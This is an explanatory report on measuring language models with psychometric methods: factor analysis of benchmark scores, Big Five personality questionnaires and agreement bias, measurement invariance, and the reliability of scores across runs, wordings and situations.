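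Scores on a named factor can also mislead. On graduate-level reasoning, the small open model Pythia-Chat-7B ranks at the top with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maimon and colleagues credit Pythia's training on scientific material, but the rotation may also be part of the explanation. It keeps the eight factors uncorrelated, so a score on one partly reflects what the other seven leave unexplained. A weak model could get a high score by doing better on a few hard tests than its other results would predict.

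### The general factor in AI scores

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The scores came from the 6 July 2026 version of the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs all models through the same tests. The leaderboard had 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu kept the 421 with scores on enough of the benchmarks.

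Four of the 12 benchmarks were "economic". GDPval tests agents on professional tasks and compares the results in pairs, while Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests them on command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific problems and coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and Zhu's main results are based on them.

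All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, and the average correlation was .79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, or 79.4% of the variance. The second was 0.91, below both Kaiser's cut-off of 1 and the 1.57 threshold from parallel analysis, so Zhu kept one factor.

The scores may still contain more than one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, which left only 2.47 for the other eleven, and a second factor would have needed nearly two-thirds of that to pass the parallel analysis. Zhu attributes the single-factor result partly to the small sample, but a larger sample with the same correlations would not have changed it, because the threshold would have fallen only towards 1 and the second eigenvalue was 0.91. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, favoured four factors.

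To measure the first factor's share of the common variance (the variance that the factors explain), Zhu extracted three factors, because a factor extracted alone accounts for 100% of it by definition. The squared loadings on the three factors added up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (7.79 out of 10.45) and about 65% of the total variance.

The exact percentage depends on how the data are handled. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the 96 complete cases fell to 89 and the share rose by almost 16 percentage points, to 90.2%. Using ranks instead of raw scores raised it to 94.5%. Every version shows a dominant factor, but the share varies too much for close comparisons with other studies.

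A curve based on release date alone explained about half the variation in scores on the first factor (R² = .505). To adjust for date, Zhu calculated how far each model scored above or below what its release date predicted on each benchmark, then repeated the factor analysis on these differences. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The 95% interval for that 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the adjustment may have made no difference. The analysis plan had set a threshold of 15 points, and Zhu reported the test as failed. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also warns against treating date only as a nuisance variable, because later models really are better in many ways and the adjustment removes some of that progress too.

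Even after the adjustment, parallel analysis supported only one factor, so by the rule fixed in advance the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, with loadings from .50 to 1.01. (Loadings can exceed 1 in an oblique rotation because they are regression weights.) The label "professional work" may not fit this factor, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers, also loaded on it at .69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

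Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above .76. Zhu's 74.5% is a share of common variance only, so the two percentages measure different quantities. Both sets of scores came from Artificial Analysis, so neither result independently confirms the other.

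Some tests may fall outside this general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models a version of Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated only .09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. However, this part of the study had at most ten models, and their average across all of the study's new tests correlated .86 with their average on the standard benchmarks.

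### Why the number of factors differs

Kearns describes two earlier attempts to find factors in language model scores. In one, Burnell and colleagues (2023) reported three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The largest explained 33% of the common variance. The factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists usually accept, which they attributed to the small number of language models.

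In 2024 Ilić and Gignac used a theory of human abilities to sort benchmarks into categories such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. That structure did not fit the data, so they settled on a general factor, which they called artificial general ability, and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

Kearns's own analysis used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and questions that language models once did poorly on. It found five factors, and the largest explained 72% of the common variance.

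| Study | Systems | Benchmarks or tasks | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures proposed in advance | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
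| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A factor needs several benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together, so adding four more banking tests to Zhu's collection might create a banking factor. Maimon and colleagues included several tests each of sentence comparison, document reading and specialist knowledge, which made narrow factors more likely to appear.

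Including both very weak and very strong models in a sample can also make the general factor look stronger, because the gap in ability raises the correlations among all the tests. Differences in models' particular strengths are easier to see when the models have similar overall ability.

The number of factors kept depends on both the retention rule and the sample size. With Kearns's 4,395 models, random data produce eigenvalues only slightly above 1, so even a small factor can pass parallel analysis. Maimon and colleagues had 60 models and 44 tasks, and at that size the largest eigenvalue of purely random scores would usually be above 3. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, is therefore lenient, and parallel analysis might well have kept fewer than their eight factors.

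One piece of evidence for the eight factors is that they reappeared in much the same form when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random. But the reduced samples overlapped heavily with the full one, so testing the factors on new models is harder. When Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to 48 older models and used them to reconstruct newer models' scores, the average error rose from 0.10 for the older models to between 0.32 and 0.42.

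Rotation affects how separate the factors look. Zhu argues that when a strong general factor is present, varimax spreads it across axes that only appear independent. Maimon and colleagues' eight uncorrelated skills are therefore compatible with a general factor, because the rotation would have made them uncorrelated whether or not one existed.

Unlike the respondents in human testing, many of the models on a leaderboard are also near-copies of one another. They may be the same model at different effort settings, or variants trained by different people from the same base. If one model with an unusual combination of strengths appears in 30 versions, that combination can look like a general pattern. The copies also make the sample seem larger than it is, which lowers the threshold for keeping a factor in parallel analysis. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove redundant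 ones, while Kearns excluded only models with incomplete results.

The scale of the scores can affect the results as much as the models do. Kearns's largest factor explained 72% of the common variance in the raw accuracies, but only 41% after a transformation that stretches differences near the ends of the scale. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation raised the share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

### A factor across models is not a mechanism inside one

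Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, not how any of them works. For example, three models might each use separate mechanisms for arithmetic and translation, but score 40, 60 and 80 on arithmetic and 50, 70 and 90 on translation because developers with more money improved both abilities more. The two tests would correlate perfectly and have a strong common factor, even though no model uses the same mechanism for both.

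Factor analysis would also miss a shared mechanism that all models relied on equally, because the models would not differ in it.

Zhu similarly argues that the leaderboard's positive correlations fit several abilities improving together over time as well as they fit a single ability. Model size is another possible common cause. In Kearns's data, a curve based on size explained 47% of the variation in scores on the largest factor. When Kearns subtracted the performance predicted from size on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. Size therefore seems to account for some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

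Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was mainly a proxy for model size. When the analysis included size and used the transformed scores, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the common variance. But transforming the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so the disappearance of the dominant factor is not good evidence that it reflected size.

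To find out whether abilities are connected within a model, researchers would have to change that model and see which scores rise or fall together. They could train it further on mathematics, for example, or vary how long it reasons before answering. Zhu's data include several settings of some models, but the analysis treats each setting as a separate respondent. Zhu planned a check on reasoning effort but did not run it.

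Suppose the supplier of K, the office agent the firm is considering, announces that an update has made K much better at mathematics. The firm cannot conclude from a general factor across models that K has also become better at dealing with customers, because the update may have changed only one of several separate abilities.

### What separate axes add

Zhu tested whether separate axes are useful when one general factor dominates. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a model's plain average on those eleven or its scores on three factors. Each prediction was fitted to four-fifths of the models and tested on the remaining fifth, with the factors re-estimated each time so that the test models could not influence them.

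With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth, τ²-Bench. Predictions also improved for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so averaging lost information about other tasks as well as paid work.

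Two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups, gave the opposite result. With these, the plain average gave better predictions for all four economic benchmarks, and using the factors increased the mean squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives these results less weight because both methods predicted worse than ridge regression even from the average alone. That is reasonable with only 96 configurations, but the analysis plan had not specified which method's results would take priority.

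The test also doesn't show whether the four economic benchmarks contain information that all the others lack. When Zhu hid one, the other three were still among the eleven benchmarks used to predict it. Hiding all four at once would have answered the question.

Surprisingly, the first of the three factors, used alone, explained only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores. The single index that predicted them so well was the plain average. Anyone who includes "general factor" scores in a profile should therefore check that those scores follow overall performance.

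An improvement from 77.1% to 80.8% is small, but a buyer may care about what an average misses. Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning setting scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than even the factor-based prediction, so GDPval itself would be worth checking for a firm that needs professional tasks done. Maimon and colleagues similarly show two models with nearly equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but very different scores on the eight skills.

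More axes do not always make a better summary. Among 13 models, the average of Maimon and colleagues' eight skill scores correlated .73 with Chatbot Arena ratings, while a plain average of task scores correlated about .86. One likely reason is that averaging the skill scores gives a minor skill, such as social and ethical judgement, as much weight as one that affects many tasks.

Radar charts also give every axis the same amount of space. Suppose a chart has ten axes and each pair correlates .8, close to the average in Zhu's data. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 9 × .8 = 8.2 out of a total of 10, so the models' overall level accounts for 82% of the variation. If model A beats model B on all ten axes, the wins mostly reflect A's higher overall level, even though the chart makes them look like ten separate reasons to prefer A.

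The shape of the profile is harder to read than its size. In this example, a model's score on one axis typically differs from its own average by only about 0.4 standard deviations, and some of that difference will be measurement error. Switching to varimax factors would make the axes uncorrelated, but would not show that the abilities are independent. A better profile would give the overall level once and then show how far each axis is above or below it, with error bars. Zhu also recommends comparing models released around the same time, because otherwise much of the difference between two profiles may reflect which model is newer.

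## Human personality questionnaires given to language models

The best-known axes of human personality also came from factor analysis. When psychologists had people rate themselves and others on adjectives such as "talkative" and "irresponsible", the ratings kept falling into five groups. The resulting axes, known as the Big Five, are openness to experience (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and concern for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed).

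Questionnaires for the five personality factors are quick to give and come with scores from very large samples of people, so many researchers have given them to language models. But the factors describe how people differ from one another, and language models may not differ in the same ways.

### Scoring an inventory

A personality inventory is a list of statements, or items, that respondents rate, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, its successor the BFI-2 has 60, and the IPIP-NEO has 300. A trait score is normally the mean of the answers to that trait's items, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) scored models the same way.

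Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a direct item and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the tester subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. Someone who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore gets 4 on both, and a neuroticism score of 4.

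To test a language model, a researcher puts an item and the answer scale into a prompt, then either lets the model write its answer or checks which of the five options the model gives the highest probability. Most of the studies below started a new conversation for each item so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

### Reliable scores from simulated respondents

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a preprint later extended to 18 models, makes the most thorough case for these questionnaires. Reliability and validity coefficients depend on differences among respondents, but a model tends to give the same answers to the same prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore varied the prompt by combining 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting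 the scale. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. Each answered 419 items from the IPIP-NEO, the Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, a common index of internal consistency. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

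Ten items with an average correlation of .30 have an alpha of 3/3.7, or .81. Instruction-tuned models' scores were much more reliable than those of base models, which have learned only to predict text. The reliability indices averaged in the mid to high .90s for the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B, while the alphas for its base version ranged from −.55 to .67.

Serapio-García and colleagues assessed convergent validity by correlating each trait's score on the long inventory with its score on the short one. For discriminant validity, they required this correlation to exceed the correlations with the other four traits by at least .40 on average.

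| Model | Same trait, two inventories | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the two inventories agreed well, but the average correlation between different traits (second column) was about .56, so a simulated respondent's extraversion score also predicted much of the rest of its profile. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty.

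Scores from the larger instruction-tuned models also correlated with the other tests roughly as human scores do. For example, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression.

In a second set of experiments, the prompts described a character with trait adjectives at nine strengths, up to "extremely". Flan-PaLM 540B's median trait score changed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest settings. Serapio-García and colleagues then had four large models write social media posts from the same character descriptions, and a separate program estimated personality from the text. Posts by characters with extremely low neuroticism often contained "happy" and "relaxing", while those with extremely high neuroticism contained "hate" and "depressed". Questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the estimates from the posts,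 compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

The comparison with people is biased in the models' favour. The prompts ranged from extremely low to extremely high trait levels, and a wide range raises correlations. The same adjectives also shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Still, the experiment shows that the prompted personality carries over from questionnaire answers to writing, which many critics of these questionnaires would not have assumed.

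All of this variation comes from prompts given to a single model. Suppose an actor plays 1,250 characters and fills in two questionnaires as each of them. Good agreement between the questionnaires shows that the actor understands the characters and the items, but not what the actor's own personality is or how two actors differ. Similarly, an alpha of .95 for Flan-PaLM does not show whether Flan-PaLM is more or less agreeable than GPT-4o.

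Correlations also don't depend on the overall level of the answers. If a model's answer to every item were half a point too high for every character, none of the correlations would change. Comparing a model's score with a person's or another model's therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it relates to its construct in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing against giving AI systems human tests, describe the relation for a single item as

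answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

This is the single-factor equation from factor analysis, with the trait as the factor and an added intercept. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, which is usually the human average for the trait. Under full invariance, two respondents with the same trait level have the same chance of giving each answer, even if they belong to different groups.

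In an invented example, people of average extraversion answer "I am talkative" with a 3 on average (the intercept), and each additional standard deviation of extraversion raises the answer by 0.5 (the loading). If models have the same loading but an intercept of 3.5, a model of average extraversion will answer 3.5 and appear to be one standard deviation above average. If models instead have the same intercept but a loading of 0.25, a half-point gap between two models reflects a difference of two standard deviations in extraversion, but a tester who assumes the human loading will read it as one.

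Researchers test invariance in grades, each of which adds a condition.

| Grade | What must be the same | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Whether both groups' answers have the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the trait goes with other things in each group, and how far apart members of a group are |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels of the two groups |

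A claim such as "language models are more agreeable than people" requires scalar invariance. A stricter level of invariance also requires equal error variances. If only a few items fail the invariance test, researchers can let those items differ between groups and base the comparison on the rest.

### Agreement bias

A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content can easily break invariance. Suppose that a model answers 4 to every item on a 1-to-5 scale. If half of the items are reverse-keyed, those answers become 2, so the model scores 3 and looks neutral. With three direct items and one reversed, it scores (4 + 4 + 4 + 2)/4 = 3.5, and with direct items only it scores 4. If the model always answers *r* and a proportion *p* of the items are reversed, its score is *r* + *p*(6 − 2*r*), which does not depend on the trait.

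A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced inventory scores 3 on each trait, which can easily be mistaken for a normal personality. In one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, people's average scores on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. They argue that a "human-like" average is weak evidence for a human-like trait, because it could easily occur without one.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, measured the bias by converting the answers to reverse-keyed items and subtracting their average from the average for direct items. The result should be near 0 for someone who answers consistently, and it is 2 for the model that always answers 4. The average was close to 0 among about a million people who had taken a 50-item inventory online. The value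 was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, far more than chance would explain. GPT-4's value was 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people's but not statistically significant.

These were three models from 2023. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56, including recent Claude and GPT-5.4 models, and compared their answers on the IPIP-NEO with those of 20,993 people. They treat a respondent's average answers as a mixture of a trait level *t* and a bias *b*:

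average on direct items = *t* + *b*
average on reversed items, before conversion = 6 − *t* + *b*.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on direct items will have low averages on reversed items, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Assuming trait and bias are independent and random error is negligible, bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the variance, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two averages.

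For neuroticism, *ρ* was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, it accounted for 9–16% among people and 81–90% among models. Five of the models each gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them lowered the models' correlations only to between .55 and .74.

A large share for bias could mean that every model is strongly biased, or that the models barely differ in the trait, perhaps because their developers train them to behave in similar ways. In either case, the scores are a poor basis for ranking models by neuroticism.

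The more capable models were less biased. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the 46 open ones across the personality and risk tests. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about double on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues still place even the most capable models outside the human range. That conclusion relies on comparing each model with the average of all the people, in which individual tendencies to agree and to disagree largely cancel out. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models as a group.

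The cause of the bias is unclear. Sühr and colleagues suggested in 2023 that human raters, whose preferences guide much of the later training, might prefer models that agree with them. But Meyer and colleagues also found models that were biased towards disagreement, which this training would not explain. Confusion over negatives such as "I do not worry" isn't the main reason either, because removing reversed items that contained a negation hardly changed the results.

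Agreement bias can also produce high reliability. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. Among models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 among people. Models' alphas were .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but around zero or below on balanced scales.

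This finding does not explain the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues reported. In the IPIP-NEO, 40–60% of each trait's items are reversed. If the simulated respondents had differed only in how readily they agreed, direct and reversed items would have correlated negatively after the reversed answers were converted, and the alphas would have been very low. The differences between respondents must therefore have been related to the items' content. Models can evidently answer based on an item's content when a prompt gives them a character, even though the differences between models without an assigned character come mostly from bias.

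### Whether the five factors reappear

A test can also fail at the lowest grade of invariance if its items do not group into the same traits as they do in humans. In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 short character descriptions for each model. In human data, each item loads mainly on its own trait, and reversed items load in the opposite direction from direct ones. None of the models showed this pattern, though GPT-4 partly separated direct from reversed items.

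They also used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well that structure reproduces the data. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index, is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers often require at least .95. When they fitted all five traits at once, the index was at most .58 for GPT-4, .36 for GPT-3.5 and .32 for Llama 2.

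People reached only .71, on a different Big Five inventory. Their answers to the BFI-2 fit acceptably only when the analysis divides each trait into three narrower parts and adds a factor for the tendency to agree with statements. The same analysis produced no solution for the models. With only 100 respondents and 60 items, even a correct structure can appear to fit badly, so the gap between GPT-4 and the human figure is less certain than the gaps for the other two.

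Because the basic structure did not fit, Sühr and colleagues did not test for equal loadings or intercepts. Llama 2's alphas averaged .94, compared with .87 for humans. Judged by reliability alone, the inventory would appear to work better on Llama 2 than on people.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), as quoted by Lin, found the hidden structure behind models' answers to be "widely arbitrary and vastly different to humans". The paper started from the idea that if a questionnaire could reveal a hidden trait behind many undesirable answers, such as a "dark" personality pattern that makes toxic replies more likely, safety testers would know where to look for harmful output.

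The 2026 position paper illustrates the problem with one item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was .60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the whole questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, with some randomness in its answers, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation.

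This demonstration is weaker than it looks because the 100 respondents were repeated runs of a single model with the same instructions. They differed only through random word choices and the effect of earlier answers on later ones. If one person filled in a questionnaire 100 times in a week, their open-mindedness would hardly change, so even an item that measured it perfectly would have a low loading across the 100 copies. Eighteen of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. The 2023 experiment with varied characters is a fairer test of whether the structure carries over.

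### Refusals and translations

Models sometimes decline to answer an item, and the tester has to decide how to score the refusal. Both studies by Sühr and colleagues counted a missing answer as 3, the neutral option. Suppose a model answers six direct items with a 5 and refuses four more. Counting the refusals as 3 gives a score of (30 + 12)/10 = 4.2, while leaving them out gives 5. Neither is clearly right, because a refusal may reflect training not to claim feelings or a body rather than a moderate amount of the trait. If some models refuse more often than others, the scoring rule for refusals can change how they rank.

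Translation can also change a test. If a translator replaces "talkative" with a word closer to "chatterbox", equally extraverted respondents would agree with the item less, which would lower its intercept. Serapio-García and colleagues gave their models questionnaires only in English, and they note that some cultures describe personality along dimensions that the Big Five leave out. Lin adds that when researchers study culture by comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English, the language of the prompt changes along with the culture it is meant to represent.

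Looking at individual items can help locate the problem. If answers to one translated item shift much more than answers to the others for the same trait, its wording is probably the cause. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. If answers to direct and reversed items all shift towards "agree", the response style has probably changed, since a change in the trait should shift the two kinds of item in opposite directions.

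### What a failed test shows

Full invariance is hard to achieve even between groups of people. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, cite a study of 12 East Asian and Northern European countries in which a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO did not achieve it, although adjusting some items still allowed useful comparisons. They think it unreasonable to expect simulated people to resemble real ones more closely than one human population resembles another. They also consider confirmatory factor analysis too sensitive to show whether poor simulations are improving. They instead compared how traits change with age in simulated and real populations, and found that the simulations matched the real populations more closely as the character descriptions became more detailed.

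This is a good reason not to treat invariance as a single pass-or-fail test. But Bai and colleagues still compare average trait scores in simulated and human populations, which requires equal intercepts. A more detailed description could, for instance, reduce agreement bias and so bring an average closer to the human one without making the simulated personality more accurate. Reporting direct and reversed items separately would help rule this out.

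The expected structure may also fail to appear because of the questionnaire. An item such as "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that language models have no stable dispositions. Ye and colleagues define a "construct" in a language model as a systematic pattern in its output, with no claim about feelings. By that definition, a model could have consistent tendencies that a Big Five inventory measures badly or misses.

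The evidence supports some uses of the scores better than others. Serapio-García and colleagues give good grounds for using an inventory to check whether a prompt has given a large instruction-tuned model the intended character. A company designing a cheerful, orderly assistant could do this, but it would still need to test how stable the character is under rewording and whether it affects the assistant's conduct. Meyer and colleagues' results are strong evidence against ranking models in their default state by published trait scores, especially scores from inventories with few reversed items. Neither set of results settles whether models have lasting dispositions of their own.

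Meyer and colleagues describe two newer approaches that may measure such dispositions better. One collects a model's judgements of more than 100,000 words and separates what all models share, each model's general lean towards one end of the scale, and its own reactions to particular words. The other asks for free-text responses to many paraphrases of the same proposition and classifies the position taken in each. They also suggest an easy change to existing questionnaires: reversing the answer scale on half of the items. Nobody seems to have tested whether this separates trait from bias as well as reversing the items' meaning does.

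In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues call for tests designed for AI from the start. These tests might replace some human traits, such as anxiety, with traits that have no human counterpart. Test developers would have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training or instructions and see whether its score changes as the theory predicts. But they would first have to decide whether they are testing a model, a model with a particular prompt, or a single conversation.

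## Whether a score repeats across runs, wordings, situations and tools

A score can repeat in one respect but not in another. Suppose K, the office agent, asks permission in 35 of the 50 risky tasks every time the firm reruns them, but in only 20 after someone rewrites the instructions. K's caution score is then reliable across runs but not across wordings. The firm could also repeat the test with another kind of office task or another harness, and the score's reliability could differ for each.

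Rerunning the same test is the check that takes the least effort and is easiest to pass. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of one prompt can differ. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which covers language models that grade other systems' output, points out that resampling the same prompt measures only this randomness. If a model always gives the same output for a given prompt, its test–retest reliability is a perfect 1.000, even if its scores would change a great deal with different phrasing.

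### How the sources of variation combine

Generalisability theory, which comes from educational testing, splits the variance of scores (the square of their standard deviation) by source. For comparisons among a set of models,

reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(wording)/*n*(wordings) + *V*(situation)/*n*(situations) + *V*(run)/*n*(runs)].

*V*(model) is how much the models' average scores differ, where each average covers all the wordings and situations that matter to the tester. *V*(wording) is how much changing the wording shifts the models' scores relative to one another, and *V*(situation) is the same for situations. *V*(run) is the remaining random variation between runs. Each *n* is the number of wordings, situations or runs the tester used, and *n*(runs) is the total number of runs per model.

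In an invented example, the variances are 1 for model, 1 for wording, 2 for situation and 1 for run.

| Wordings | Situations | Runs in total | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/(1 + 1 + 2 + 1) | .20 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1/(1 + 1 + 2 + 0.033) | .25 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1/(1 + 0.1 + 2 + 0.1) | .31 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1/(1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.05) | .47 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.005) | .83 |

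The second row is the one most likely to mislead. If the tester repeats all thirty runs with the same wording in the same situation, the old and new scores will correlate about .99. The effects of that wording and situation repeat along with the models' real differences, so the stable part of the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the correlation is 4/4.033. But only a quarter of the variance in those scores would carry over to new wordings and situations, and even a million runs would not raise that share above .25.

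The last row crosses ten wordings with twenty situations and runs each combination once. Twenty situations, each with its own wording and one run, would also give .83 with a tenth of the runs, but crossing lets the tester estimate each variance separately and see which one adds the most error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends doing this in a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use, then calculating how much error a larger study would have with different numbers of items, wordings and repeats.

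A pilot study is worthwhile because the largest source of error differs from case to case. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats three prompting strategies as a sample of those in common use, and argues that they contributed little variance compared with other sources.

The formula applies to comparisons between models. A wording that lowers every model's caution score by ten points does not change its result, because the differences between models stay the same. But if the firm requires an agent to ask first in 90% of risky tasks, that wording could make every agent fail the requirement, so its effect also has to count as error.

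### Rewording and reordering questionnaires

Researchers noticed early that models' answers to personality questionnaires depend on the prompt. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli reported this in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2024), according to Tosato, Helbling and colleagues in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025). But the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes an early study in which GPT-3.5 and the small model Alpaca-7B were nearly as stable as people.

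Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models the same reworded inventories. They wrote three variants of each item in the Chinese version of the BFI-2. For example, respondents to the original inventory agree or disagree that they are talkative and sociable. In the variants, they said how similar they are to such a person, whether that description of them is accurate, or how often it applies.

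Sixty people aged 18 to 30 completed all four versions twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their first and second scores ranged from .74 to .91, depending on the trait and version. Wang and colleagues measured agreement across the versions with an intraclass correlation, which ranged from .88 to .93.

Four models (ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B) then completed each version 100 times. ChatGLM3-6B's average extraversion total, on a scale from 12 to 60, was 37.9 on the original and 37.7 and 39.4 on two of the variants, but 30.8 on the variant about accurate descriptions. The standard deviation across runs of the original was only 2.3. Running only the original 100 times would therefore have given a precise average without revealing that one rewording would lower it by seven points.

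Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were much less consistent than the people, but their figures do not allow a direct comparison. They report correlations among 60 people, which show whether people keep their positions relative to one another, but the mean and variance of 100 runs for each model, which show how much its scores change. The people also had an advantage because they filled in all the versions within a day and could remember their earlier answers, whereas every model run started afresh.

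Tosato and colleagues tested more models and repeated the tests in more ways. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of "dark" traits such as narcissism to open models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). They used 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases, and mostly turned off the models' random word choice.

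Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Changing the order of the questions shifted scores, but only when the model could see its earlier answers. The common practice of starting a new conversation for each item therefore removes the problem, but it also leaves out a real effect of earlier answers if the agent will be working in long conversations.

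Models that reasoned before answering varied more from run to run, although they assigned higher probability to the answers they gave. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models produced different justifications each time, which led to different answers. Keeping the conversation history made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Rewriting the items to suit a language model ("Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects") made no clear difference to the variability.

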